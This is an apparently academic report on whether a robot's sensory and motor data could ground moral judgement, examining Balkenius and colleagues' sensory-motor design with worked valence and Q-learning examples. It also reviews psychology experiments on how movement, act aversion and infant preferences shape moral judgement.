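# Can Sensory and Motor Data Ground Moral Judgement in Artificial Agents?

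## What is being asked

Researchers in machine ethics try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. They call such a machine an artificial moral agent, which Misselhorn (2022) describes in *Artificial Moral Agents* as a system that can make moral decisions and act on them. The machine need not be sophisticated, and one of Misselhorn's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner with a ladybird in its path.

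Most work in the field gives the machine its morality as rules or as examples that people have already judged. Some roboticists want more than this. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) argue in *Outline of a sensory-motor perspective on intrinsically moral agents* that robots could and should ground their moral behaviour in their own perceptions, movements and bodily states, and they list seven abilities that such a robot would need. Philosophers have long doubted that descriptive facts alone can establish what anyone ought to do. Whether the two groups disagree depends a good deal on what "ground" means.

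The example used throughout this report comes from Balkenius and colleagues. A robot is in a room with two people. One person hits the other, who cries out, and the robot's camera and microphone record it.

### What the robot has, and what a verdict would add

At the lowest level, the robot's sensory and motor data are numbers. They include pixel values many times a second, the changing air pressure at its microphone, readings from its own body such as joint angles and battery charge, and a record of the commands it has sent to its limbs and the results. The robot's own arms may not move while it watches the blow, but its joint angles still matter because it has swung an arm before and stored what followed.

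Software can extract a lot from these numbers. Balkenius and colleagues mention the pitch profile of the cry, the look of pain on a face, body posture and pupil dilation, and in 2016 they could already cite working systems for reading voices, faces and movements. The robot can also predict that an arm on this path will reach that shoulder, and that a cry tends to follow. With a good enough predictive model, it can answer some counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if some fact were different. For example, it can work out that there would have been no cry if the arm had stopped short.

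Suppose all of this works perfectly. The robot then correctly concludes that the first person hit the second, that it hurt, that the first person meant it to hurt, and that the punch was not playful. Balkenius and colleagues note that a robot would have to learn to tell playful punches from malicious ones. These conclusions are facts, meaning truths about how things are rather than about what anyone ought to do or what is good or bad. Inferring from pixels that the first person meant to hurt the second is a serious engineering problem, but solving it does not yet produce a moral verdict.

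"The blow was wrong" is instead a normative claim, which means it concerns what people ought to do, what is right or wrong, or what counts as a reason. It adds that the first person should not have struck the blow and had a reason not to.

A factual claim can easily be mistaken for a moral judgement. "Nearly everyone who watched this recording would condemn the blow" resembles a moral judgement, but it is a fact about viewers. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, distinguish descriptive ethics, which studies how people actually judge and behave, from normative ethics, which looks for the criteria that should govern behaviour. A robot that predicted human condemnation without error would have a complete descriptive ethics of hitting, but one could still ask whether the condemnation was right. The same applies to a valence, a number that represents how good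 or bad a state counts as being for the agent. If the robot's program assigns a large negative valence to cries, that is a fact about the robot rather than a moral judgement.

The difference affects how anyone could check the robot's work. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, compare moral verdicts with image recognition. Whether a picture shows a giraffe is an objective fact, so a classifier's answer can be checked against it. The existence of objective, universal moral values is controversial, and even people who believe in them accept that finding out what is permissible is a harder kind of problem than recognising a giraffe. An engineer needs a moral view to score the robot's report that a blow was wrong, but not to score its report that the blow landed.

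### Judging and merely behaving

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act is right or wrong. Behaviour can fit such a verdict without resulting from one. Suppose a robot is built to keep a house quiet. When one person hits another and the victim cries out, the robot rolls over and blocks the attacker's arm. An onlooker would approve, but the robot is only acting to stop the noise. Covering the victim's mouth would have served that purpose just as well, and the robot would have done nothing if the victim had stayed silent.

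Kant drew this distinction for people, and Misselhorn recalls his example of the prudent merchant, whose self-interest only accidentally coincides with duty. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, applies it to machines. A cash dispenser gives out the right amount of money, so it acts according to ethics, but only because its designers made it that way. Moor is interested in a robot that acts from ethics, one that can pick out the ethically important information in a situation and work out what to do. Moor's robot also has general principles, which it interprets to fit the case. Whether moral judgement needs such principles is part of the dispute, so the definition used here does not require them.

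Engineers can reasonably set these questions aside. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) openly defer the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and address how to get machines to act as if they were moral agents. That may be enough for a driverless train, their opening example. Balkenius and colleagues cannot defer the question, because they hold that their robots would generate moral judgements of their own rather than merely mimic human morality.

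Such a judgement would need more than perception. According to a standard theory that Misselhorn traces to Hume, a reason for acting combines a belief with a pro-attitude, which is a state, such as a desire, that marks something as a thing to bring about. Someone goes to the library because they want to read *Anna Karenina* and believe the library has a copy. In the hitting case, the belief might be that the blow is causing pain, and the pro-attitude might be that pain ought to stop. The camera and microphone help with the belief. It is harder to explain where the robot gets the pro-attitude and what would make it the right one to have.

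### Three meanings of "ground"

Suppose a robot sees one person hit another and hears the second person cry out. To say that these data ground a moral judgement can mean that they cause the robot to acquire it, so that it classifies hitting as wrong from then on. It can also mean that they give the judgement's terms their meaning, so that "wrong" is tied, for this robot, to episodes like this one and is more than a string of letters. Or it can mean that they justify the judgement, by giving good reason to conclude that the first person acted wrongly.

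A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. The difference between causing an attitude and justifying it is the easiest to see, because the same observation can cause quite different attitudes. Balkenius and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues in which children aged between about three and a half and six watched a model behave aggressively towards a doll. When these children later had the doll to themselves, they were more likely to attack it than children who had seen no aggression. The doll could not cry out, so this is not a clean test of the hitting case, where much of the learning is meant to come from the victim's cry. But Balkenius and colleagues say that the robot's response can vary in the hitting case too. After seeing the blow, it might lower the value it attaches to the victim, as someone who gets hit, or raise it to compensate,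 depending on the situation. If one recording can push a robot either way, the fact that a recording produced an attitude does not by itself help justify that attitude.

Something similar may hold for people. In *Ethical Know How and the ethical world*, Heijmeskamp quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim that people have quick, automatic moral intuitions and produce justifications for them only afterwards, when someone asks. If Haidt is right, the causes of a person's moral judgement are often separate from the reasons they give for it. The judgement may still be justified, just as the answer to a sum can pop into someone's head and still have a proof.

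A fact can also justify a moral commitment without having caused the agent to acquire it. If a manufacturer installs the sentence "hitting people is wrong" in a robot that has never seen anyone being hit, the robot's sensors played no part in its acquiring that commitment, but the pain that hitting causes may still be what justifies it.

Meaning is also distinct from the other two. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, which Misselhorn retells, Searle sits in a room and follows a manual that pairs incoming Chinese symbols with outgoing ones. The people outside take the answers for those of a Chinese speaker, but Searle understands none of it. A robot might likewise learn from thousands of recordings to output "wrong" after every blow, without the word meaning anything to it. Sensors could plausibly supply the meaning, since the robot, unlike Searle in the room, has blows and cries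 to connect its symbols with. But even that wouldn't guarantee that the robot judges hitting to be wrong, because a speaker who knows what "wrong" means can still say that hitting is not wrong.

In the hitting case, "justify" covers two steps. Few people would dispute that the cry justifies the belief that the second person is in pain. Whether the pain justifies the moral judgement is contested.

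Balkenius and colleagues do not separate these meanings. The mechanisms they describe are mostly causal and explain how a robot's experience could change the values it attaches to actions and agents. They conclude that such robots would be "true moral agents" within the scope of their experience, which seems to require more than a causal explanation. A working robot of their design would be strong evidence for the causal claim, but it would not show that the robot's verdicts were justified, just as the fact that people hold moral opinions does not show that those opinions are correct.

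### Top-down and bottom-up design

Machine ethicists usually classify their designs as "top-down" or "bottom-up", terms that Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach introduced in 2005 and that Wallach and Allen used in their book *Moral Machines*. The idea of top-down design grew out of a technical question. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Allen (2010) recalls first asking whether a computer could compute the ethical theories of Kant or Bentham.

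Top-down design means encoding such a theory in software and using it to rank the available actions. A top-down robot watching the blow might be programmed with the utilitarian principle of maximising well-being, which it would apply to what its camera records. Allen and colleagues see two obstacles. The first is that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or none at all. The second is that the consequences of any action continue without limit, so some principles cannot be effectively computed.

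In bottom-up design, moral behaviour develops through learning or evolution. According to Wallach (2007), the designers give the system goals or standards to meet or learn about, but these do not by themselves determine its control architecture, the internal organisation that selects its actions. The process is usually compared to the way a small child learns what is acceptable without a theory. A bottom-up robot would go through many episodes like the blow and adjust itself after each.

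This question does not fit well into the dispute between bottom-up designers, who rely on data, and top-down designers, who rely on principles, partly because most bottom-up learners do not learn from plain facts. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a machine that learns how to act from enough "correctly labeled data", but whoever labels a recording "wrong" has already supplied the moral verdict. Skills4Good's *Teaching Morality to AI Machines* quotes Wallach and Allen on an agent that "is rewarded for behavior that is morally praiseworthy", which requires somebody to know what is praiseworthy before the training starts. Evolution does not obviously avoid the problem. Wallach asks how anyone would describe the survival of the "most moral", and without some description a programmer has nothing to select for. The sensory-motor proposal is unusual among bottom-up designs because the correction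 comes from the victim's cry and the robot's own response to it, without anyone labelling the scene.

The distinction between top-down and bottom-up is also imprecise. A top-down robot still needs sensors to detect that one person has hit another. A bottom-up robot may learn a principle such as "do not cause pain" from repeated blows. Many designs are hybrids, which in Misselhorn's account start from a framework of values and adapt it to particular settings by learning. Zhong and colleagues concede that researchers can reasonably class the same technique as either top-down or bottom-up.

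Researchers also disagree about the separate, practical question of which route is wiser. Misselhorn would confine bottom-up systems to strictly controlled laboratory conditions, because their behaviour is hard to predict and their decisions hard to reconstruct. Stenseke, in a doctoral thesis at Lund, argues that developers should build moral machines bottom-up, paying close attention to the human practices they will operate in. Either could be right about the engineering without settling what justifies a verdict, because "top-down" and "bottom-up" describe the causal process by which a machine acquires a commitment.

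### The answers on offer

One answer is that sensory and motor data are enough. On this view, a robot with the right kind of body, enough experience of other agents and the ability to learn from their reactions will come to judge the blow wrong without being given a moral rule.

Another answer is that data can ground a moral judgement only with the help of a principle. The recording can show that someone got hurt, but only a general directive such as "do not cause pain without good reason" makes the hurt count against the blow. This answer has roots in Hume's doubts about getting an "ought" from an "is". In G. A. Cohen's version, the most basic principle must hold whatever the facts are.

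Particularists think that a fact can be a moral reason in a particular case without any general principle behind it. They answer that the robot needs a trained sensitivity to what matters in the situation it faces.

The remaining answer is that moral facts are among the data, so a suitably trained observer can perceive that the blow was wrong much as anyone can perceive that it was hard. If so, the earlier list of facts, from the landing of the blow to the intention behind it, should also have included its wrongness.

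## How a robot could learn to judge from its own experience

Balkenius and colleagues try to show in detail how sensory and motor data could be enough to ground moral judgement. Their paper outlines a design, with formulas, and draws on many experiments with people, but they did not build or simulate the robot.

Balkenius and colleagues were reacting against proposals modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. To obey that law, a robot would have to understand it fully, reason perfectly about consequences and always perceive its situation accurately. Robots in 2016 could do none of this, and the researchers thought rules so general and abstract would have flaws anyway.

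In their scene, a robot watches an attacker hit a victim. At a minimum, they want the robot to work out that the victim has been hurt by the attacker, and then to feel an appropriate emotion, such as anger or compassion. The emotion should move the robot to reproach the attacker by showing what it feels, and perhaps to get in the way of the next blow. The seven competences are the parts of a machine that could do this.

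### From the robot's body to its emotions

The first competence is a body with needs. To go on working, a robot must keep certain quantities, such as its battery charge, within limits. Balkenius and colleagues call these essential variables, and they add simulated hormones that alter how the robot perceives and acts. This competence turns readings from the robot's own body into levels of arousal and pleasure. A flat battery is bad for the robot even if nobody has labelled it bad, and Balkenius and colleagues want to base the robot's values on facts like this. They put "judge" in quotation marks when they write that the robot will then be able to judge what is good or bad for itself and for others. The battery example explains only how the robot could judge what is good or bad for itself, so any concern for others has to come from elsewhere in the design.

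The second competence is development, through which a robot adopts values as its own over a long history of living with people. Cañamero had already worked on robots that form attachments and regulate their arousal with human help, and Balkenius and colleagues expect similar processes to pass on moral values. Two robots with different upbringings should react differently to the same blow. Balkenius and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this to compare moral principles experimentally. Such an experiment would show how upbringing affects behaviour, but it would not establish which robot had turned out better.

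The third competence, social emotion, is the first to be described mathematically. It computes an emotional state from events and the robot's expectations. Balkenius and colleagues borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, in which an emotional state E is a list of four non-negative numbers. Hope is the expectation of something good, and fear is the expectation of something bad. Relief follows when a feared event does not happen, and frustration when a hoped-for event does not. Shame is a social version of fear, the expectation of contempt or ridicule, and pride is a social version of hope, the expectation of praise.

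The robot then reduces the four numbers to one, the valence V, by multiplying each emotion by a weight and adding the results:

V(E) = (1 × hope) + (−1 × fear) + (1 × relief) + (−1 × frustration)

The formula above puts relief third and frustration fourth so that the weights match their stated meaning. Balkenius and colleagues print the weights as (1, −1, 1, −1) and explain that hope and relief count as positive, while fear and frustration count as negative. But they list the omission of a good event (frustration) third and the omission of a bad one (relief) fourth. In that order, the weights would make frustration pleasant and relief unpleasant. Balkenius and colleagues left the weights unchanged in the journal version.

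A similar weighted sum gives the robot's arousal, which it can use to decide how much attention an event deserves.

What the robot expected also matters. Balkenius and colleagues write the valence of its reaction as

V(Eₜ₊₁) = V(Eₜ) − V(E′ₜ)

where Eₜ is the actual outcome and E′ₜ is the expected one. If the robot expected a valence of −0.5 and the blow produced −0.8, its reaction has a valence of −0.3. If it expected −0.8, the reaction is zero. Taken literally, this means that a robot in a violent household would stop reacting to blows once it had learned to expect them, which is awkward for a design in which the reaction is supposed to make the robot step in.

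The formula makes more sense as a rule for learning. The authors point out that it resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. There, a difference of zero means only that the system has nothing left to correct, so it keeps the value it has already learned. This value, written Q(s, a), is the expected value of taking action a in situation s. In the simplest case, the robot keeps a table of these values and usually picks the action with the highest one. It would be better for the robot to intervene because hitting has a low stored value than because the latest blow surprised it.

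### Learning from other people's actions

A robot with only these abilities would have to hit people to find out how they react. The fourth competence, observational learning, lets it learn by watching. The robot observes someone else's action and the emotional reactions of those involved, then revises the value it assigns to that action. When the attacker's blow produces a cry, the robot lowers the value of hitting just as if it had struck the blow itself.

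This works only if seeing a punch activates the same motor codes in the robot as throwing one, because the robot has to recognise the attacker's action as one it could perform. Balkenius and colleagues mention a possible biological model, mirror neurons, which are brain cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. If the robot lowers the value of hitting in general, and not only of hitting in this room, they describe it as "implicitly coding that 'hitting' is bad".

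The robot can also attach a value to the attacker. This saves computation, because a robot that recognises a habitual attacker can prepare to step in without analysing the whole scene again. But a low value is not the same as blame. Balkenius and colleagues say it might reflect that the attacker is stronger, more dominant, hostile or "bad", and being stronger does not deserve blame.

All of this depends on the robot identifying the right cause. If a door slams just as the fist lands, a robot that connects the cry with the door will learn nothing about hitting. Through causal perception, the fifth competence, the robot uses the movements of bodies and objects to work out who acted on whom. It can then begin to infer intention and responsibility. Because people see causes and intentions even in simple moving shapes, the authors think engineers could program the visual rules involved into a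 robot.

The sixth competence is learning what actions lead to. A Q-value records how well an action turned out but not what happened, so a robot that has stored −0.4 for hitting has no record of the victim's cry. Balkenius and colleagues therefore have the robot store pairs ⟨aᵢ, oᵢ⟩ of an action and its outcome, such as hitting and a cry, or blocking an arm and no cry. It learns these pairs from its own actions and from watching others. It can then plan by starting from a desired outcome and searching the pairs for an action that has produced it. However, a robot whose goal was to hear the victim cry could use the same search to find that hitting achieves it.

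Understanding the goals of others, the seventh competence, takes in someone's behaviour and gives out an estimate of what they are trying to do. It relies on a generative model, which predicts behaviour from a situation and a goal:

B = G(s, φ)

Here, s is the situation that the robot can observe, φ stands for hidden parameters such as the person's goal, and B is the behaviour that the model G predicts. The robot uses G in reverse, observing the behaviour and searching for the value of φ that best explains it.

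In the paper's example, a person moves near an object, and the robot tests whether the person's path fits approaching the object, avoiding it or ignoring it. If approaching fits best, the person probably wants the object, so clearing the way would help them and blocking it would hinder them. In the hitting case, the robot might consider whether the attacker was swatting a wasp, reaching for a shelf or trying to hurt the victim. If the fist follows the victim's shoulder as the victim ducks, trying to hurt the victim fits best. The robot has then learned what the attacker wants, but it still needs a basis for helping the victim rather than the attacker.

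Balkenius and colleagues build empathy and compassion from these parts. On their account, a robot is empathetic when it predicts another agent's reaction and reproduces that reaction in its own emotional system, and compassionate when it then looks for an action that will help.

### The hitting case in numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since the outline gives none. After the blow, the robot reads the victim's face and voice and reproduces the victim's emotional state in its own system: hope 0.1, fear 0.7, relief 0 and frustration 0.2. The victim mainly fears another blow, has a little hope that it is over, and is frustrated because the afternoon was supposed to be peaceful. The valence is

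V = 0.1 − 0.7 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.8

Balkenius and colleagues mention a standard algorithm called Q-learning but do not write out its update rule. Without the part that looks ahead to later situations, the rule is

new Q = old Q + learning rate × (V − old Q)

The learning rate controls how much one experience changes the stored value. The part in brackets is again the outcome minus the expectation. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the robot starts with no view of hitting, so its old Q is 0. After the first blow, the new value is 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4. A second identical blow lowers it to −0.6 and a third to −0.7, and further blows bring it closer to −0.8. If standing still has a value of 0, the robot will tend not to hit anyone.

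Now change the weight on fear from −1 to +1 and leave everything else as it was. The same blow, with the same cry and the same emotional state, gives

V = 0.1 + 0.7 + 0 − 0.2 = +0.6

The value of hitting rises to +0.3 after one blow, +0.45 after two and about +0.53 after three. This robot therefore learns to favour hitting, and showing it more blows only strengthens the preference.

### What kind of thing is the weight?

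Both robots have the same recordings and agree that the victim is afraid, that the attacker caused the fear and that the attacker meant to. They differ only in one sign, and nothing in the recordings could show which sign is correct. An engineer would quickly notice that the second robot had gone wrong, but only because the engineer already thinks that frightening people is bad.

The misprinted order of the weights has the same effect on a smaller scale. A robot built with the weights exactly as printed would treat the victim's frustration as good, and no amount of observation would correct this.

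Defenders of the design could reply that the reversed robot is impossible by definition, because fear is the expectation of something bad, so a state that the robot counts as good cannot be fear. They could add that the robot's body determines what is bad for it, since a flat battery will stop it working whatever weights the programmer chooses.

This is a reasonable reply for the robot's own fear. But the fear in the example began as the victim's, and it affects the robot's valence only because the designers made the robot reproduce it. They could have built a spiteful robot that dislikes its own fear but enjoys other people's, or one that recognises fear in others and is indifferent to it. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) provides some evidence that recognition is not enough. Its simulated agents shared food reliably only when the experimenters coupled their internal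 states, and perceiving a partner's need did not produce sharing by itself.

The weight is a line of code and a fact about the robot, like the capacity of its battery, but choosing it commits the designers to something like the claim that other people's fear counts against whatever causes it. That claim is a bridge premise, a normative premise that links a fact (the victim is afraid) to a moral conclusion (the attacker should not have struck). The robot need not represent the premise as a sentence, but its learning depends on the weight.

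Balkenius and colleagues make at least one such decision openly. They note that their mechanisms would also make jealousy and envy possible, and they doubt there would be any reason to implement either emotion. That is probably good advice, but it comes from the designers' view of which emotions are worth having, not from the robot's own experience.

The weight is still much less specific than a moral rule. With one general aversion to other people's fear, the robot could learn to avoid hitting, shoving, threatening and many other things that its designers never listed as wrong. If the mechanisms work, this would be a real achievement, and it would support the claim that data can cause a robot to acquire moral attitudes.

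People do not choose all their early aversions either. A baby does not decide to dislike pain. If this does not disqualify people from making moral judgements, it is hard to see why it should disqualify a robot. But starting with an aversion does not justify the judgements that a person or a robot builds on it.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

Balkenius and colleagues anticipate the objection that their framework is too shallow because it relies on direct experience and leaves out questions about right and wrong. They answer that this is why it is promising, because a robot that has learned from episodes of hitting will be able to detect hitting again, whereas a robot with an explicit rule against harm may be unable to connect the rule with what its camera records. This is a good argument about meaning, since it explains how the robot's moral categories could be tied to events in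 the world, but it does not address whether the robot's verdicts are justified.

Balkenius and colleagues also accept that a blow is an easy case. Their harder example is a community in which people think it terrible to raise a flag upside down. The robot would struggle to tell who was responsible or to interpret people's reactions to the flag, and it would need to understand what the flag symbolises. The authors do not expect a first, minimal robot to manage this.

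A robot could perhaps learn from the disapproving faces of bystanders, but its update rule would treat frowns at wrongdoing the same way as frowns at people whose accent or clothes the bystanders dislike.

The robot also lacks language, so nobody can explain a norm to it or point out a subtle distinction. The authors hope that a robot could reason about the norms it had come to endorse if it learned language as children do, while learning about the rest of its world. People could then also give it explicit moral rules, although it would still have to ground these in its seven competences. This would make the design a hybrid of bottom-up and top-down methods.

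The main limit is the quality of the robot's role models. It will pick up some of its values from the agents around it, most of whom will be human, and the authors ask how good an example we set. They distinguish acting on what one thinks is right, which a moral robot could learn to do, from acting in a way that is "ultimately right", which they say philosophers are still discussing. The robot's morality will depend on where it spends its "formative years", but they maintain that it will still be moral in the sense that it acts consistently with its emotional and causal appraisals of situations.

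The robot with the reversed weight also passes this test, because it appraises hitting as good and acts accordingly. Either consistency is too weak a standard for being moral, or Balkenius and colleagues are assuming that the robot's appraisals start from acceptable weights. Their distinction also limits their claim. If the robot learns only what it thinks is right, its experience has not justified its judgement of the blow, even if that judgement is correct.

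### After the outline

Nobody appears to have published work on a robot that combines all seven competences. The paper by Balkenius and colleagues has only four citations in Scopus, according to the University of Hertfordshire's page on it, which suggests that few researchers have followed it up. *Ideas from Developmental Robotics and Embodied AI on the Questions of Ethics* (2018) also proposes that robots should learn ethics by interacting with people, without coded rules. It calls the architectures for doing so "still speculative", including the roboticist Minoru Asada's plan for developing empathy from a robot's sense of itself and others.

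The closest successor, *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), comes from Balkenius's own university and defends bottom-up design at length. Stenseke, who thanks Balkenius for help with supervision, began the project in 2020 eager to build moral machines in a nearby robot lab, but reports not having reached the lab four years later.

The project did produce simulated agents. In Stenseke's *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022), artificial neural networks serve as virtues, which the agents adjust from experience. A "eudaimonic reward", named after the Greek word for flourishing, evaluates the outcomes of their actions. These agents show that a bottom-up system can run in a simple simulated world, but they do not implement the 2016 outline, and someone has to specify the reward.

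In the thesis, Stenseke imagines a sceptic and a robot builder arguing about a case much like the blow. The sceptic says that one must be able to feel pain to understand that punching someone in the face is bad. The builder replies that pain is just a state to avoid, such as damage to one's tissue. The builder concludes that a robot with damage sensors and a simple learning algorithm could learn what is harmful, and that with mechanical fists it could find out what happens when it punches people.

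Stenseke leaves the argument unresolved, but the builder's robot has an obvious defect. Its sensors register damage to itself, so it would learn to avoid punching people who punch back, but would learn nothing from punching people too weak to retaliate. The design by Balkenius and colleagues is better because the victim's distress changes the robot's values even when the robot is in no danger. Their robot can also learn by watching, so it doesn't have to punch anyone itself.

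Stenseke argues for working bottom-up mainly because it is hard to start from a moral theory. Suppose a whole community agrees that its robot should be utilitarian. The developers must still decide whether to count pleasure or satisfied preferences, whose to count, and whether the robot should assess each act separately or follow rules that usually have good results. Then they have to turn these decisions into an algorithm and make it work in a particular environment. Each step leaves so much room for interpretation that the finished robot may not reflect what the community had in mind.

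Stenseke recommends starting from a practice instead, such as medicine, teaching or driving, and only where there are good reasons to hand moral decisions to a machine. The practice determines what the machine must be able to do. It also comes with professional codes and expectations about how people in a given role should behave. A self-driving car, for example, could imitate a smooth chauffeur who knows the local traffic etiquette. Disagreements are also easier to manage, because people need to agree only on what the car should do, not on the ultimate reasons for it. If the available technology cannot meet the demands of the practice, Stenseke thinks the developers should give up building a machine for it and work on something else.

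This is sensible engineering advice, but it gives little support to the idea that plain sensory and motor data are enough. A robot that learns from professional codes and role expectations is already learning from people's views about what it ought to do. Those views can be wrong. Stenseke cites slavery and misogyny as examples of societies refusing to recognise people as moral agents, and a robot that learned from such a society could learn to do the same. Imitation can also go wrong when the practice is sound. One of Stenseke's fictional robots tries to learn courage by copying a group of reckless thrill-seekers, then rushes into a burning building without proper equipment and gets in the firefighters' way.

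Stenseke also points out that a learning system works towards some score or goal, and that its developers need a fairly clear idea of it before training begins. In the moral case, Stenseke writes, this "presupposes that we have an answer to the questions we seek". For the robot watching the blow, the score is its valence, and its designers have to supply part of the answer by making fear negative.

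## What people read from movement, and whether it should count

The design by Balkenius and colleagues assumes that a robot can infer much of what matters about a blow from how bodies move. Psychologists have tested how far people do the same, sometimes by showing them a harmful event as a few moving shapes and asking which shape behaved worse. People respond to physical details, including some that few would give as reasons for their judgement.

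### Cylinders, cones and fireballs

Iliev, Sachdeva and Medin (2012), in *Moral Kinematics*, showed students clips of an imaginary planet where cylinders and cones live. Fireballs are harmless to cylinders but kill cones. In every clip, a cylinder's behaviour led to a cone touching a fireball and dying. The students compared pairs of clips and marked which cylinder had acted worse.

In the first experiment, 22 students compared eight clips in every possible pairing. They judged it worse to push the cone into the fireball than to push the fireball into the cone in 57% of the relevant comparisons, and worse to set a still object moving than to redirect a moving one in 59%. Both figures were reliably above the 50% expected by chance, but only by a small margin.

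In the second experiment, sixteen students saw 15 pairs of clips. The clips in most pairs differed in one physical respect, and Iliev and colleagues predicted that more motion, force or contact would look worse. Across all the pairs, 80% of choices went the predicted way, a much higher figure than in the first experiment. The figure was 92% for longer contact, 86% for a longer approach and 76% for greater force. One pair set motion against contact. In one clip the cone bounced off a stationary cylinder into the fireball, and in the other the cylinder moved out of the cone's way and let it crash. Although the cylinder that moved never touched the cone, 81% of the students thought it had acted worse.

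The 80% is a tally of choices, not the accuracy of a model fitted to some judgements and tested on others. The clips in a pair were nearly identical, and the six-point scale had no midpoint, so a student who thought two cylinders equally bad still had to choose one. The experiment shows that people break such ties in a consistent direction, but it gives little evidence of how much physical details matter when the cases also differ in other ways.

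In the third experiment, 120 students compared written dilemmas in which someone in charge could save five subordinates only by sacrificing another. Physical factors still had an effect, as 61% thought it worse to act on a stationary victim than on a moving one. But the job of the person in charge mattered more. Students judged an army officer's decision less bad in 86% of the comparisons that included it, whatever the causal path. Iliev and colleagues suggest that people find it less surprising for an officer to sacrifice soldiers than for a laboratory manager to sacrifice research assistants. An artificial agent could detect a uniform with a camera, but it would also need knowledge of armies to know what officers may ask of soldiers.

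The introduction told the students that fireballs kill cones, but they already thought that killing was bad, and the films did not supply that attitude. A robot without it could rank the clips by force or distance just as reliably, but it would have no reason to call the top-ranked clip the worst rather than the best.

### From movement to minds

Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann, also in 2012, explained moral intuitions partly through force dynamics, the intuitive sense that one thing tends to move or stay put while another acts against that tendency. This helps to explain who seems to be interfering with whom, but Nagel and Waldmann also needed a norm of non-interference to explain the moral judgement. In their account, even a judgement that closely follows the physics depends on a norm the viewer already holds.

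Julian De Freitas and George Alvarez (2018) showed that the visual system can easily sway moral judgements. Viewers watched an ambiguous car collision that ended with a person injured. The researchers altered other details of the display that are known to affect whether one event seems to cause another, including timings on the scale of milliseconds. When the changes made the car look more like the cause, viewers' moral judgements shifted too. The visual data influenced these judgements without justifying them, since a driver's guilt does not depend on the timing of an irrelevant event elsewhere on the screen.

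*Moral dynamics*, published in 2021, proposes that viewers use what they see to infer the agent's mental states and the causal role of the agent's action, and base their moral judgements on those inferences. It disputes the view, which results like these might suggest, that people map visual features straight onto moral judgements. For example, someone who crosses a room to hit a person probably wanted to do it more than someone who lashed out at a person standing next to them, so the long approach could look worse because of what it reveals about the attacker.

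Iliev and colleagues doubted that this explanation was enough, because their written dilemmas stated the actor's intention and the physical details still affected readers' judgements. That is some evidence for a direct effect. But stating what someone intends doesn't specify how strongly they want it or how reluctant they are, and readers may still have inferred this from the physical details.

Other research supports giving mental states a large role. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review experiments in which people judged how wrong an act was mainly by how much the agent wanted and expected harm, whether or not harm followed. Blame and punishment depended more on outcomes. People given a distracting task could still tell accidents from deliberate harm, but they judged the accidents more harshly. Young children also focus on outcomes, and begin to excuse accidents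 at about four or five.

A robot that learns from cries would have trouble judging failed attacks. If an attacker swings and misses, and the victim is facing the other way and never notices, the robot would have no distress to copy into its own emotional system, so the missed punch would not lower the value it assigns to hitting. People tend to condemn a failed attempt as much as a successful one. To do the same, the robot would need to use its estimate of the attacker's goal, and its designers would have to decide that a bad goal counts against an act even when the act does no harm.

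The pixels themselves probably don't hold the useful information either. In *MoralNet* (Lauer, 2025), models that used only low-level visual features predicted very little about how people classify images morally, while a model that used the identity of the objects did much better. This agrees with the experiments on movement, where viewers needed to know which shape was alive and which was deadly before the motion meant anything.

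### Aversion to the act itself

The robot in the 2016 outline stores a low value for hitting, so it avoids hitting without having to imagine a victim each time. People may acquire something similar. The psychologist James Blair proposed in 1995 that when an action such as hitting is repeatedly followed by someone's distress, the action itself becomes unpleasant to perform.

Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder* (2012), used pretend attacks to test whether people have such an aversion. Some of the 108 participants hit a research assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under his trouser leg), fired a replica handgun at his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and carried out two similar attacks. Others watched someone else perform the attacks. A third group made comparable movements with no pretend victim, such as hammering an imaginary nail. Everyone who performed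 or watched the attacks knew they were harmless.

The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which is average blood pressure divided by the heart's output and multiplied by 80. It rises when blood vessels constrict, which psychologists associate with negative stress. In the minute before each action, it rose by an average of 75 among people about to attack, 34 among those about to watch an attack and 29 among those about to do something harmless. If concern for the victim were the only cause, watching should have been about as stressful as attacking. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people are averse to the act as well as to its outcome.

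The link to moral judgement is weaker. Among the 71 people with usable data, those whose blood vessels constricted more were less willing to endorse killing one person to save several (r = −0.32, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). An earlier study in the same paper found a similar correlation when 51 people rated how acceptable it would be to push someone off a sinking lifeboat, but none when they answered yes or no. People who had just performed the attacks did not answer the dilemmas differently from the others. The reaction may contribute to the judgement, or both may come from a more general sensitivity to threat.

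Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) later tried to separate the two sources of feeling. In most of their experiments, people's dislike of performing harmless but nasty actions, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, predicted their condemnation of harm better than their distress at seeing others suffer did. This fits the idea that people judge an attacker partly by imagining making the movement themselves. Balkenius and colleagues want something close to this from a robot whose motor codes respond to a punch it sees.

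Cushman and colleagues point out that an aversion to certain movements may not extend to every harmful act. Signing an order for torture or pressing a button that releases a bomb involves no movement that people associate with a victim's distress, so it may produce no aversion. A robot that had learned to avoid hitting could likewise fail to avoid these acts.

### The evidence from infants

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that infants preferred a helpful character to an unhelpful one. The infants watched a character try to climb a steep hill while a Helper pushed it up and a Hinderer pushed it down. When they could choose between the two, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the Helper. If babies have this preference before anyone teaches it to them, that would suggest that moral attitudes need little instruction.

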